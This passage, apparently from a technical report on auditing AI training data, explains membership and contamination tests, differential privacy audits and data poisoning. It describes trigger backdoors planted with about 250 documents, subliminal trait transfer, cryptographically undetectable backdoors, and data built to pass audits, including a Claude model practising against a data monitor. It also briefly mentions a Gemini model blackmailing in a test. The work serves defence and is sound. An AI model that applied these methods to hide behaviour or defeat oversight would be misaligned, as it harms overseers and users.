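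### Dataset inference

An author usually cares about a whole body of work rather than a single paragraph. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models, adds up weak evidence from many records.

1. The author supplies texts that the developer may have used and comparable texts that have never been public.
2. The auditor splits each set in two and runs 52 membership tests on the first halves.
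3. A simple linear model learns which of the tests separate the two sets and how much weight each deserves.
4. The auditor applies these weights to the second halves, with up to 1,000 texts from each set, and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Because the last step uses fresh texts, the linear model gains nothing from patterns that occurred by accident in the first halves.

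Comparing many texts can reveal a difference between members and non-members that is too small to classify a single text. Suppose the average scores of the two groups differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for a single text is then about 0.53, which is nearly useless. But with 1,000 texts in each group, chance would produce such a difference only about 1% of the time.

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using all 20 parts of the Pile. On the largest model, they correctly identified the training data in every part. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the developer did not use the data, so a threshold of 0.1 is too lenient for an accusation. Many of the values, however, were below 10⁻³⁰. They got no false positives when they compared two sets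 of unused texts, but each set had only 500 texts, which makes a small mismatch harder to notice.

Averaging magnifies differences unrelated to training as much as those caused by it. If published chapters are slightly more polished than drafts, 1,000 of them may be enough to wrongly indicate that a developer trained on the book. Authors could prevent this by randomly choosing which of several equivalent texts to publish, but few have done so, and other people may still quote or discuss the published ones. For older collections, *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) objects that new texts from the same source may be impossible to obtain.

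### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether a model trained on a benchmark, and the test needs no unpublished data. It compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in other orders. If the published order is arbitrary, the model should have no systematic tendency to assign it a higher probability unless it trained on the file, in which case it may have learned which question follows which.

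The auditor computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in the published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles the model finds more likely than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Suppose the auditor tries 999 shuffles of the 100 maths questions and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then p = (0 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.001. Without contamination, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest. If the model assigned a higher probability to 49 of the shuffles, p would be 0.05.

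With m shuffles, this version can never give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into about 50 pieces. In each piece, they compare the published order's score with the average score of the shuffles, then they test whether the published order scores higher on average across the pieces.

They tried both versions of the test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten benchmarks in its training data. The tests missed all three benchmarks that appeared once but detected all seven that appeared ten times or more. For those seven, the version with pieces gave p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ or less. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

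Oren and colleagues then audited LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They advise caution. They ran about 30 tests, so the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck was about 3%.

The guarantee fails if the order of the questions in the file is not arbitrary, for example because they are numbered. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU had this problem. They recommend that benchmark authors shuffle new benchmarks before release and say publicly that they did. The test also misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions, or if the training data includes only one of them, such as in a forum post, because a single question has no order.

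### Why a negative result proves little

Suppose a membership test flags 10% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that were not, and an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a certain story. If the test flags the story, that probability rises to 91%. If it does not, the probability falls only to 48%, because the test misses most of the texts that were in the data.

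A developer who wants to avoid detection can make negative results even less informative by rewording the training data. When Ertan and colleagues had language models reword texts without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned on the reworded versions, the membership tests they tried became much weaker. A developer could reword a benchmark, a novel or a virus protocol in the same way.

A negative result is more useful when the auditor knows what the test would have caught. Oren and colleagues planted benchmarks in the training data of a small model, and infer from the results that the models they audited are unlikely to have seen most of the test files more than two to ten times. This inference covers only complete copies in the published order, and assumes that the audited models memorise text about as well as the small one.

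All of these tests also require the auditor to have something to look for, such as a story, a canary or a benchmark file. An auditor who is worried about poisoned records usually has no copy of them, so they have to search the model for hidden triggers instead.

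## Differential privacy: noisy answers, bounded influence and tests of the claim

Membership inference works because training on a record changes the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a result. A randomized procedure M, such as a noisy count or a training run, satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

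P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the result hardly depends on whether the record was included. At ε = 0.1, one record raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure. Simple counts don't need it, while private training usually needs a δ of 10⁻⁵ or less.

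People use this definition for three purposes that are easy to confuse. A developer can add noise to its answers when an auditor asks about the data. It can also limit each record's effect on the model's weights during training. An auditor can test a developer's claim to have trained that way.

### Why exact answers give the data away

An auditor who can ask for many exact counts can work out what individual records contain. Suppose the auditor asks how many of the developer's four records contain maths question 17, and the answer is 1. The auditor then asks the same about records 1, 2 and 4, and the answer is 0. Record 3, the forum post, must therefore contain the question.

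Banning questions about chosen records would not solve the problem, because the auditor can also choose the text to search for. If one document contains "my PIN is" followed by four digits, the auditor can find the whole PIN with 40 counts, ten for each digit. A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave would not prevent this, since the auditor learns the PIN from the permitted answers.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors in the answers do little to protect the data either. In their setup, a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, and an attacker asks how many 1s are in each of many random groups. If every answer is off by much less than √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the bits with not many more than n questions. For a billion records, √n is about 32,000. A developer therefore has to limit the number of questions or give very inaccurate answers.

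### Noisy counts

Differential privacy gives the developer a way to calculate how much noise to add. The calculation starts from the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change the true answer. For a count of matching documents, Δ is 1. The developer then adds a random number z from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density is

p(z) = (ε ÷ 2Δ) · e^(−ε|z|/Δ).

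Adding or removing a record shifts this curve by at most Δ, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Its standard deviation is √2 · Δ/ε, or about 1.4 for a count at ε = 1.

Suppose 250 of a billion documents contain a hidden trigger phrase, as in the earlier sampling example. At ε = 1, the noisy count will fall between 240 and 260 in all but about one in 22,000 cases. If no document contains the phrase, the noisy count has about a one in a billion chance of exceeding 20, so the auditor can easily tell the two datasets apart.

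The same noise hides a single match. If only the forum post contains question 17, the true count is 1 instead of 0, and no answer is more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. Noisy counts can therefore help an auditor look for hundreds of poisoned documents, but an illustrator cannot learn from them whether a developer used one drawing.

An auditor who does not know the trigger phrase has to guess, and each guess adds to the total ε, which reaches kε after k questions at ε each. If the developer allows a total of 1 for 100 candidate phrases, each answer gets ε = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141. A phrase that appears in no document then has about a 4% chance of a noisy count of 250 or more, so about four of 100 harmless phrases would look as suspicious as the real one. With 10,000 candidates, the standard deviation rises to about 14,000, which is too much noise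 to detect a phrase that appears in 250 documents. Tighter accounting, which allows a small δ, makes the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, but the auditor still cannot try every possible phrase.

Noise also gives a dishonest developer an excuse. It could report a count of 0 and blame the noise, or draw random numbers until one cancels the 250 matches. The developer therefore has to prove that it drew the noise fairly. Biswas and Cormode devised zero-knowledge proofs for noisy counts in 2022, according to Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

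### How private training works

In private training, the developer adds the noise during training itself. The standard method is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent in which each step works as follows:

1. The developer picks a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1 and a gradient has length 5, the developer multiplies it by 0.2.
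4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate.
5. It uses the result to update the weights.

Clipping caps the sensitivity of the sum at C, and the noise masks each record's remaining effect. The total ε depends on the noise multiplier σ, the chance of picking a given record at each step and the number of steps.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's 1-billion-parameter model of the same name, which at its release was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google used the 13-trillion-token dataset of an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B, and trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its AI chips. Each batch held about 518,000 text sequences, because a large batch dilutes the noise.

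VaultGemma's privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document or a person. The developers split long documents across several sequences, so a novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 of them. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A patient who appears in many letters gets much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests.

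The developers tested whether the model had memorised its training data by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

This privacy came with a large loss of accuracy. The table shows scores in percent on school science questions (ARC-E), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA).

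| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

According to its developers, VaultGemma performs at the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text written by VaultGemma and Gemma 3. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% on average and Gemma 3 scored 51.9%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design.

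Private training also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what data a developer used. Under VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of unused sequences can flag at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of the sequences used in training. If a developer trains privately on an illustrator's captions without permission, the model will provide almost no evidence of it.

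### Why bounded influence does not rule out poisoning

Private training limits how much any one record can change the model, so it also protects against a poisoned one. This protection weakens quickly as an attacker adds more poisoned records.

Start with a clean dataset D₀ and add poisoned records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on. Let p₀ be the probability that training on D₀ produces a model with the attacker's hidden behaviour, and p₁, p₂ and so on the same for the other datasets. If δ is 0, each addition multiplies the probability by at most e^ε:

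p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀
p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀
…
pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀

Suppose ε is 1 and p₀ is one in a million. With one poisoned record, the probability is below three in a million. With 14 records, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability. With 250 records, the factor is e^250, or about 10¹⁰⁸. To limit the effect of 250 records to a factor of e, the developer would need ε = 1/250 = 0.004, which is 500 times stricter than VaultGemma's.

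A positive δ makes the bound worse, because it adds a term that also grows with every record:

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With VaultGemma's published values, this term alone exceeds 1 at 13 sequences. An auditor who knows only those two values therefore can't rule out poisoning with 13 sequences, however rare the behaviour is in clean models.

These are worst-case limits, so 250 poisoned documents may still fail against a privately trained model. Clipping and noise could well make an attack harder, but an auditor would need experiments to establish that and could not infer it from the stated ε.

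### Testing a claimed ε

A developer's stated ε rests on a mathematical proof about the training method. The proof may contain a mistake, the software may have a bug, or the developer may have reduced the noise to get a better model. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of Apple's differential privacy system, which found one component running with the protection switched off.

Auditors can check the claim with membership inference. Suppose an auditor trains many models with a certain canary and many without it, then applies a test that flags models it believes were trained on the canary. For the test's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), the definition of differential privacy requires

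TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR).

If the test flags 30% of the models trained with the canary and 1% of those trained without it, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. This disproves a claim of ε = 2 but is consistent with a claim of ε = 4.

But the auditor has to allow for chance. If the auditor flagged 300 of 1,000 models of one kind and 10 of 1,000 of the other, the result would show with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.7. Training a large language model 2,000 times for such a test would be too expensive for anyone.

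### Auditing in one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many models with many canaries in one model.

1. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains once, on its own data and the chosen canaries.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as how far training lowered the model's loss on it.
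4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not. It makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are 1 to 1. If δ is 0, the finished model can shift those odds to at most e^ε to 1, so each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1).

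At ε = 1 this is 73%. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, a claim of ε = 1 is almost certainly false, because the chance of such a result if it were true is less than one in 10,000. With 95% confidence, ε is at least about 1.6. Steinke and colleagues proved that this calculation remains valid when all the guesses concern the same model, and they extended it to a positive δ.

A test of the method used an image classifier, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. The auditor saw the weights after every training step and could insert canaries with artificial gradients, the easiest kind of canary to detect.

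| ε according to the mathematical proof | Maximum chance of a correct guess (δ = 0) | Lower bound on ε from the audit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

A developer who claimed ε = 2 but trained with only enough noise for ε = 4 could have passed this audit, because the auditor would have measured 1.8. The test can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm one, because a low result may mean that the training was private or only that the canaries and the scoring were poor.

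The audit is weaker still if the auditor sees only the finished model and can insert only real images. Steinke and colleagues found that, in that setting, adding more ordinary training data made the results much looser, which is discouraging for audits of language models trained on billions of documents. The audit also depends on the developer to insert the canaries. If the developer recognises them and drops them all, the auditor's guesses will be no better than chance, and the model will look perfectly private.

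### What one run can never reveal

Better canaries would not remove every weakness of one-run audits. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves this with three simple procedures. Each has an infinite ε, meaning no privacy guarantee, yet even the best possible one-run audit can do little better than random guessing.

- **Name and Shame** picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so nearly all its guesses are blind.
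- **All or Nothing** publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p, and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor's expected share of correct guesses is ½ + p/2. If p is 1%, that is 50.5%.
- **XOR** takes a dataset of 0s and 1s and publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows every bit except one can work out the last. The auditor chose all the bits by coin flip and does not know the results when guessing, so it learns nothing about any single bit.

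Differential privacy must protect every record, for every possible output, against someone who knows all the other records. A one-run audit measures what a typical output reveals about a typical record to someone who knows much less. Keinan and colleagues proved that these differences account for the whole gap between the audit's best result and the true ε. The older method of training many models has no such gap if the auditor chooses the right datasets and does enough runs.

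The XOR problem matters most for DP-SGD, because every update mixes the gradients of many records and the canaries obscure one another's effects. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that avoid this interference.

An auditor who arrives after training cannot insert canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing records known to be in the training data with records known not to be, much as medical researchers use observational studies when a randomized trial is impossible. The two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training, as in the membership tests that detected only a difference in dates. The method corrects for such differences, but the auditor has to rely on the correction being accurate.

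### Proving that the training was private

Only a mathematical proof can establish an upper limit on ε, and it applies only if the developer followed the method. Confidential-DPproof, which Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues published in 2024, provides a zero-knowledge proof that the developer did so. The system turns the whole DP-SGD run into a large set of equations. The developer and the auditor generate the random seed together, so the auditor must be online, and nobody else can check the proof afterwards.

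This account of Confidential-DPproof comes from *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing system designed to avoid those restrictions. VeriDP proves each training step separately. The proof shows that every record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset, and that the developer correctly computed and clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the weights. Each proof also covers the one before it, so the auditor checks only the last. The paper reports that VeriDP was faster than Confidential-DPproof on simple regression models with moderate or large batches, but sometimes slower with very small ones.

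The random seed needs special care. A developer could train with many seeds and keep the run in which the noise did the least damage, and the noise would then no longer be random. In VeriDP, the developer commits to a secret number k and computes the seed for each step as

s = k ⊕ H(Com(k) ‖ context),

where Com(k) is the commitment, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and the context includes the step number and the dataset's commitment. This prevents the developer from changing k later, but it could still try many values of k in private before publishing one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore suggest that it publish Com(k) before training and add a public random number to the context.

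The table gives the time to prove 20 batches of 32 images on one processor core.

| Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 53 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes |

The final proof is about 4 kB, and the auditor can check it in a few milliseconds. But generating the proof for ResNet-18 took more than eight seconds per image, so a single pass over its 50,000 training images would take nearly five days. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences, counting repeats. Even if each sequence took no longer to prove than one of these images, proving them all on a single core would take more than 13,000 years. It is also unclear whether the paper's timings use full-strength cryptography, because it reports a 255-bit field in one place but elsewhere describes a faster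 61-bit field as the default and warns that this may not be secure enough.

VeriDP does not certify how the developer chose the training settings. If the developer tried 50 learning rates on the private data and proved only the best run, the choice of learning rate may reveal something about the data. Like ZkAudit, VeriDP does not protect against poisoned records.

### Spot checks by an enclave

Ge and colleagues give up complete proof in exchange for speed. Their system uses an enclave on an ordinary processor to supervise a GPU that has no protection of its own.

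1. The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights and the secret random seeds.
2. At each step, the GPU computes the gradients, clips them and sends their average to the enclave.
3. The enclave rejects any average longer than C, since an average of clipped gradients cannot exceed that length.
4. With a 10% probability, the enclave recomputes the average itself. The GPU cannot know in advance which steps it will check.
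5. The enclave adds the noise and updates the weights. Only then does it send the GPU the seed for that noise, so the developer cannot adjust the gradients to cancel it.

Training continues while the enclave runs its checks, and the enclave signs a certificate only after all of them pass. If a developer forges the gradients in m steps, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9^m, which is 99.5% for 50 forged steps but only 41% for five.

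As in proof-of-learning, a developer could use the tolerance for rounding differences to push the model slightly at every step. The enclave therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total grows too large. In the least strict setting tested, this limits the hidden pushes to the equivalent of about ten fully forged steps, with 95% confidence.

Ge and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning two older language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on the GPU. Running everything inside the enclave would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. They used AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the enclave types that the TEE.fail attack broke, so a developer who controls the machine might be able to forge the certificate.

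By design, the system may miss a few forged steps. To measure how much a developer could gain from them, Ge and colleagues used forged gradients to steer private models towards better, non-private ones. With 50 forged steps, accuracy or text quality rose by less than one point on every task but one, where it rose by 2.3 points. Membership inference showed no measurable increase in leakage.

A developer that wants to leak a particular record, rather than improve the model, could do far more harm. Ge and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, m forged steps out of T, with N training records, raise ε to

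ε′ ≈ ε · √(1 + (m/T)(4N² − 1)).

With 5,000 records and 50 forged steps out of 20,000, ε grows about 500-fold, so the actual ε could be about 1,000 when the certified value is 2. Ge and colleagues argue that a developer interested only in accuracy has no reason to forge steps. The certificate's value therefore depends partly on the developer's motives, which the enclave cannot check.

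## Poisoned data and datasets built to pass

The developer's motives matter even more when an auditor is looking for poison. If an outsider has planted poisoned records on the web and an honest developer has unknowingly collected them, the developer wants to find them, so it will run any test the auditor suggests and let its own staff read whatever the test flags. A developer that has shaped its own data so that the model passes the audit and misbehaves afterwards will instead study the audit function and look for data that gets past it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that an outsider usually controls only a small part of the data, while a dishonest developer controls all of it and can also alter the model's weights.

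### How little poison an outsider needs

The figure of 250 poisoned documents in earlier examples comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

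The hidden behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was harmless. Souly and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The amount of clean data made almost no difference. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. If a fixed number of documents is enough, large models are easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places where an attacker can post. Large models would be the hardest to poison only if attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the data.

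Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results cover simple behaviours, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that they do not prove 250 documents could teach a large model something complex, such as secretly sending out a user's data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

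In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training and worked more often in the larger models. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. The main experiments used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did, at 0.1% of the training text.

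*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that size had the opposite effect. It examines poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift towards the favoured name, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two experiments used different behaviours and fine-tuning, so it is unclear when a larger model is safer.

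### When no test recognises the poison

If the auditor knows the trigger phrase, even a noisy count will reveal 250 copies of it. Otherwise the auditor needs a function that recognises poisoned documents in general, and nobody has one. A developer could still use ZkAudit to prove, correctly, that a classifier flagged none of a billion documents even though 250 of them were poisoned.

Sometimes a person reading every record would find nothing either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

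1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes picks cats much more often than before.

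Code and written-out reasoning can also carry a trait, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). An auditor who searched the number lists for the word "cat" would correctly report a count of 0.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Cloud and colleagues attributed it to shared starting weights and found no transfer between models that started from different ones. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between such models, but it was much weaker. They compared students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives their results for small Pythia models.

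| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments it appeared only at some adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer in a small model when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in training, but only 12.9% with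 no system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

The evidence on cleaning the data is also mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Students from the Pythia model family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but those from the OLMo family acquired only 5% to 36%. So a developer cannot count on shuffling to remove a trait.

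Subliminal learning is therefore unreliable for an attacker, but a developer can cause it by accident, because developers often fine-tune a model on answers that another model wrote. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied two unwanted behaviours in a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini: confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviours, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. They trace both behaviours largely to the model that wrote the original answers, but do not yet know which examples or features of the data still pass them on after filtering.

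Screening can also fail against a determined adversary. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model practise against a data monitor until it produced training data that passed but still made a small research model misaligned. A correct verdict on one dataset may also not hold after a developer combines that dataset with another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

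### Backdoors that are not in the data

A dishonest developer may not need bad data to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

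Suppose first that the bank can only send applications to the model and read its decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company can then add such a backdoor to any model, and that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning ones that nobody can forge without the key.

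If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the lattice problems used in modern cryptography. For the networks, it is sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

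In both cases the developer uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. An audit of the dataset would find nothing, because the dataset is sound. A proof of every training step would also pass if the developer could choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply them, or that several servers generate them together. The fixed seed that Choi and colleagues proposed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, also removes most of the developer's choice. The mathematical proof that such backdoors are possible in principle does not cover the way developers train large language models, so it does not show that current models contain them.

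Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors introduced only through poisoned data cannot have this kind of protection. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should trigger the hidden behaviour. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can repeat the training to get a model that recognises those inputs. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the attacker could not have taught it to the first model either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

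The defender needs those examples. Investigators may have some after an attack, but an auditor who does not know whether a backdoor exists has none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness or write a backdoor directly into the weights, both of which a dishonest developer can do.

### Data chosen to pass a known test

Auditors often use public test data, which the developer can see in advance and exploit. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants a model that rejects nearly all claims. An auditor demands a zero-knowledge proof that the model is accurate on a set of test claims. The insurer picks training data that makes the model right on those claims and wrong on most others. It can then truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure and that the model passed the test.

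In the experiments, a model could score above 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh records from the same population. Other models treated men and women almost identically on the audit data but almost as differently as possible on other data. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reliably detect the deception. The main experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

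Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes for cryptographic audits and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three had no protection against this attack. The other three did not fully specify the procedure but suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes works as intended, but it proves a statement about one fixed set of test records, while the auditor wants to know how the model will treat everyone else.

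The repair is to change the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model and, if the test involves it, to the training data.
2. The auditor draws n fresh test records at random from the population that the model will serve.
3. The developer proves the committed model's score on those records.

The developer can no longer fit the model to the test, because the test does not exist until the model is fixed. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ for chance. The auditor passes the model if its measured error is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model that meets the limit t, or of passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, is then at most

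2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 records, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than 2 percentage points is below one in 1,000. If the limit is 5% and the margin is 2 points, a model passes with a measured error of up to 7%. Its true error is then very probably no more than 9%. The insurer's model, with an error above 70%, would fail. zkLLMPoT already follows this order.

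The repair works for accuracy because the auditor can draw new cases from the same population. It helps much less with questions about the training data, because the developer chose that data and nobody can redraw it. An early commitment stops the developer from deleting documents after the auditor reveals a list of suspicious phrases, but it has no effect on poison not on the list.

Fresh test records are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If one in a million ordinary inputs contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one strange answer would hardly change the score.

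Luck and colleagues acknowledge that their repair does not extend to Confidential-DPproof, a method for proving that a model was trained privately. A developer can follow the training method exactly and still weaken one person's privacy by including that person's record many times. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record with a separate key, so that the developer can prove that every record comes from a different person. They do not give an efficient version of this scheme or prove that it would stop other kinds of forged data, and leave both to future work.

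### Origin records and limits on sources

Such a signature is one form of origin record, which states where a piece of training data came from, who supplied it and when. The signed collection records that a consent audit needs could also serve as origin records. A developer could use them to prove in zero knowledge that every document came from an approved source, without disclosing the documents. They would also make the tags in Verifiable Fine-Tuning more useful, because the developer could no longer relabel a record at will.

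Origin records are especially valuable for data that AI models wrote. An auditor cannot tell from a list of numbers that the model that produced it loves cats, but can use the origin record to identify that model and ask for an audit of it. The auditor has reason to look more closely if the developer is about to train a copy of the same model on the list.

An origin record does not show that the content is safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and the origin records for the altered pages would still correctly list Wikipedia as the source. Someone also has to check that each signing key belongs to a real person or organisation, since a dishonest developer could invent thousands of signers.

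Auditors could also limit how much data any one source contributes. A percentage limit gives little protection, because an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. A source limited to 0.01% of a billion documents could still supply 100,000, which is 400 times as many as the attack needed.

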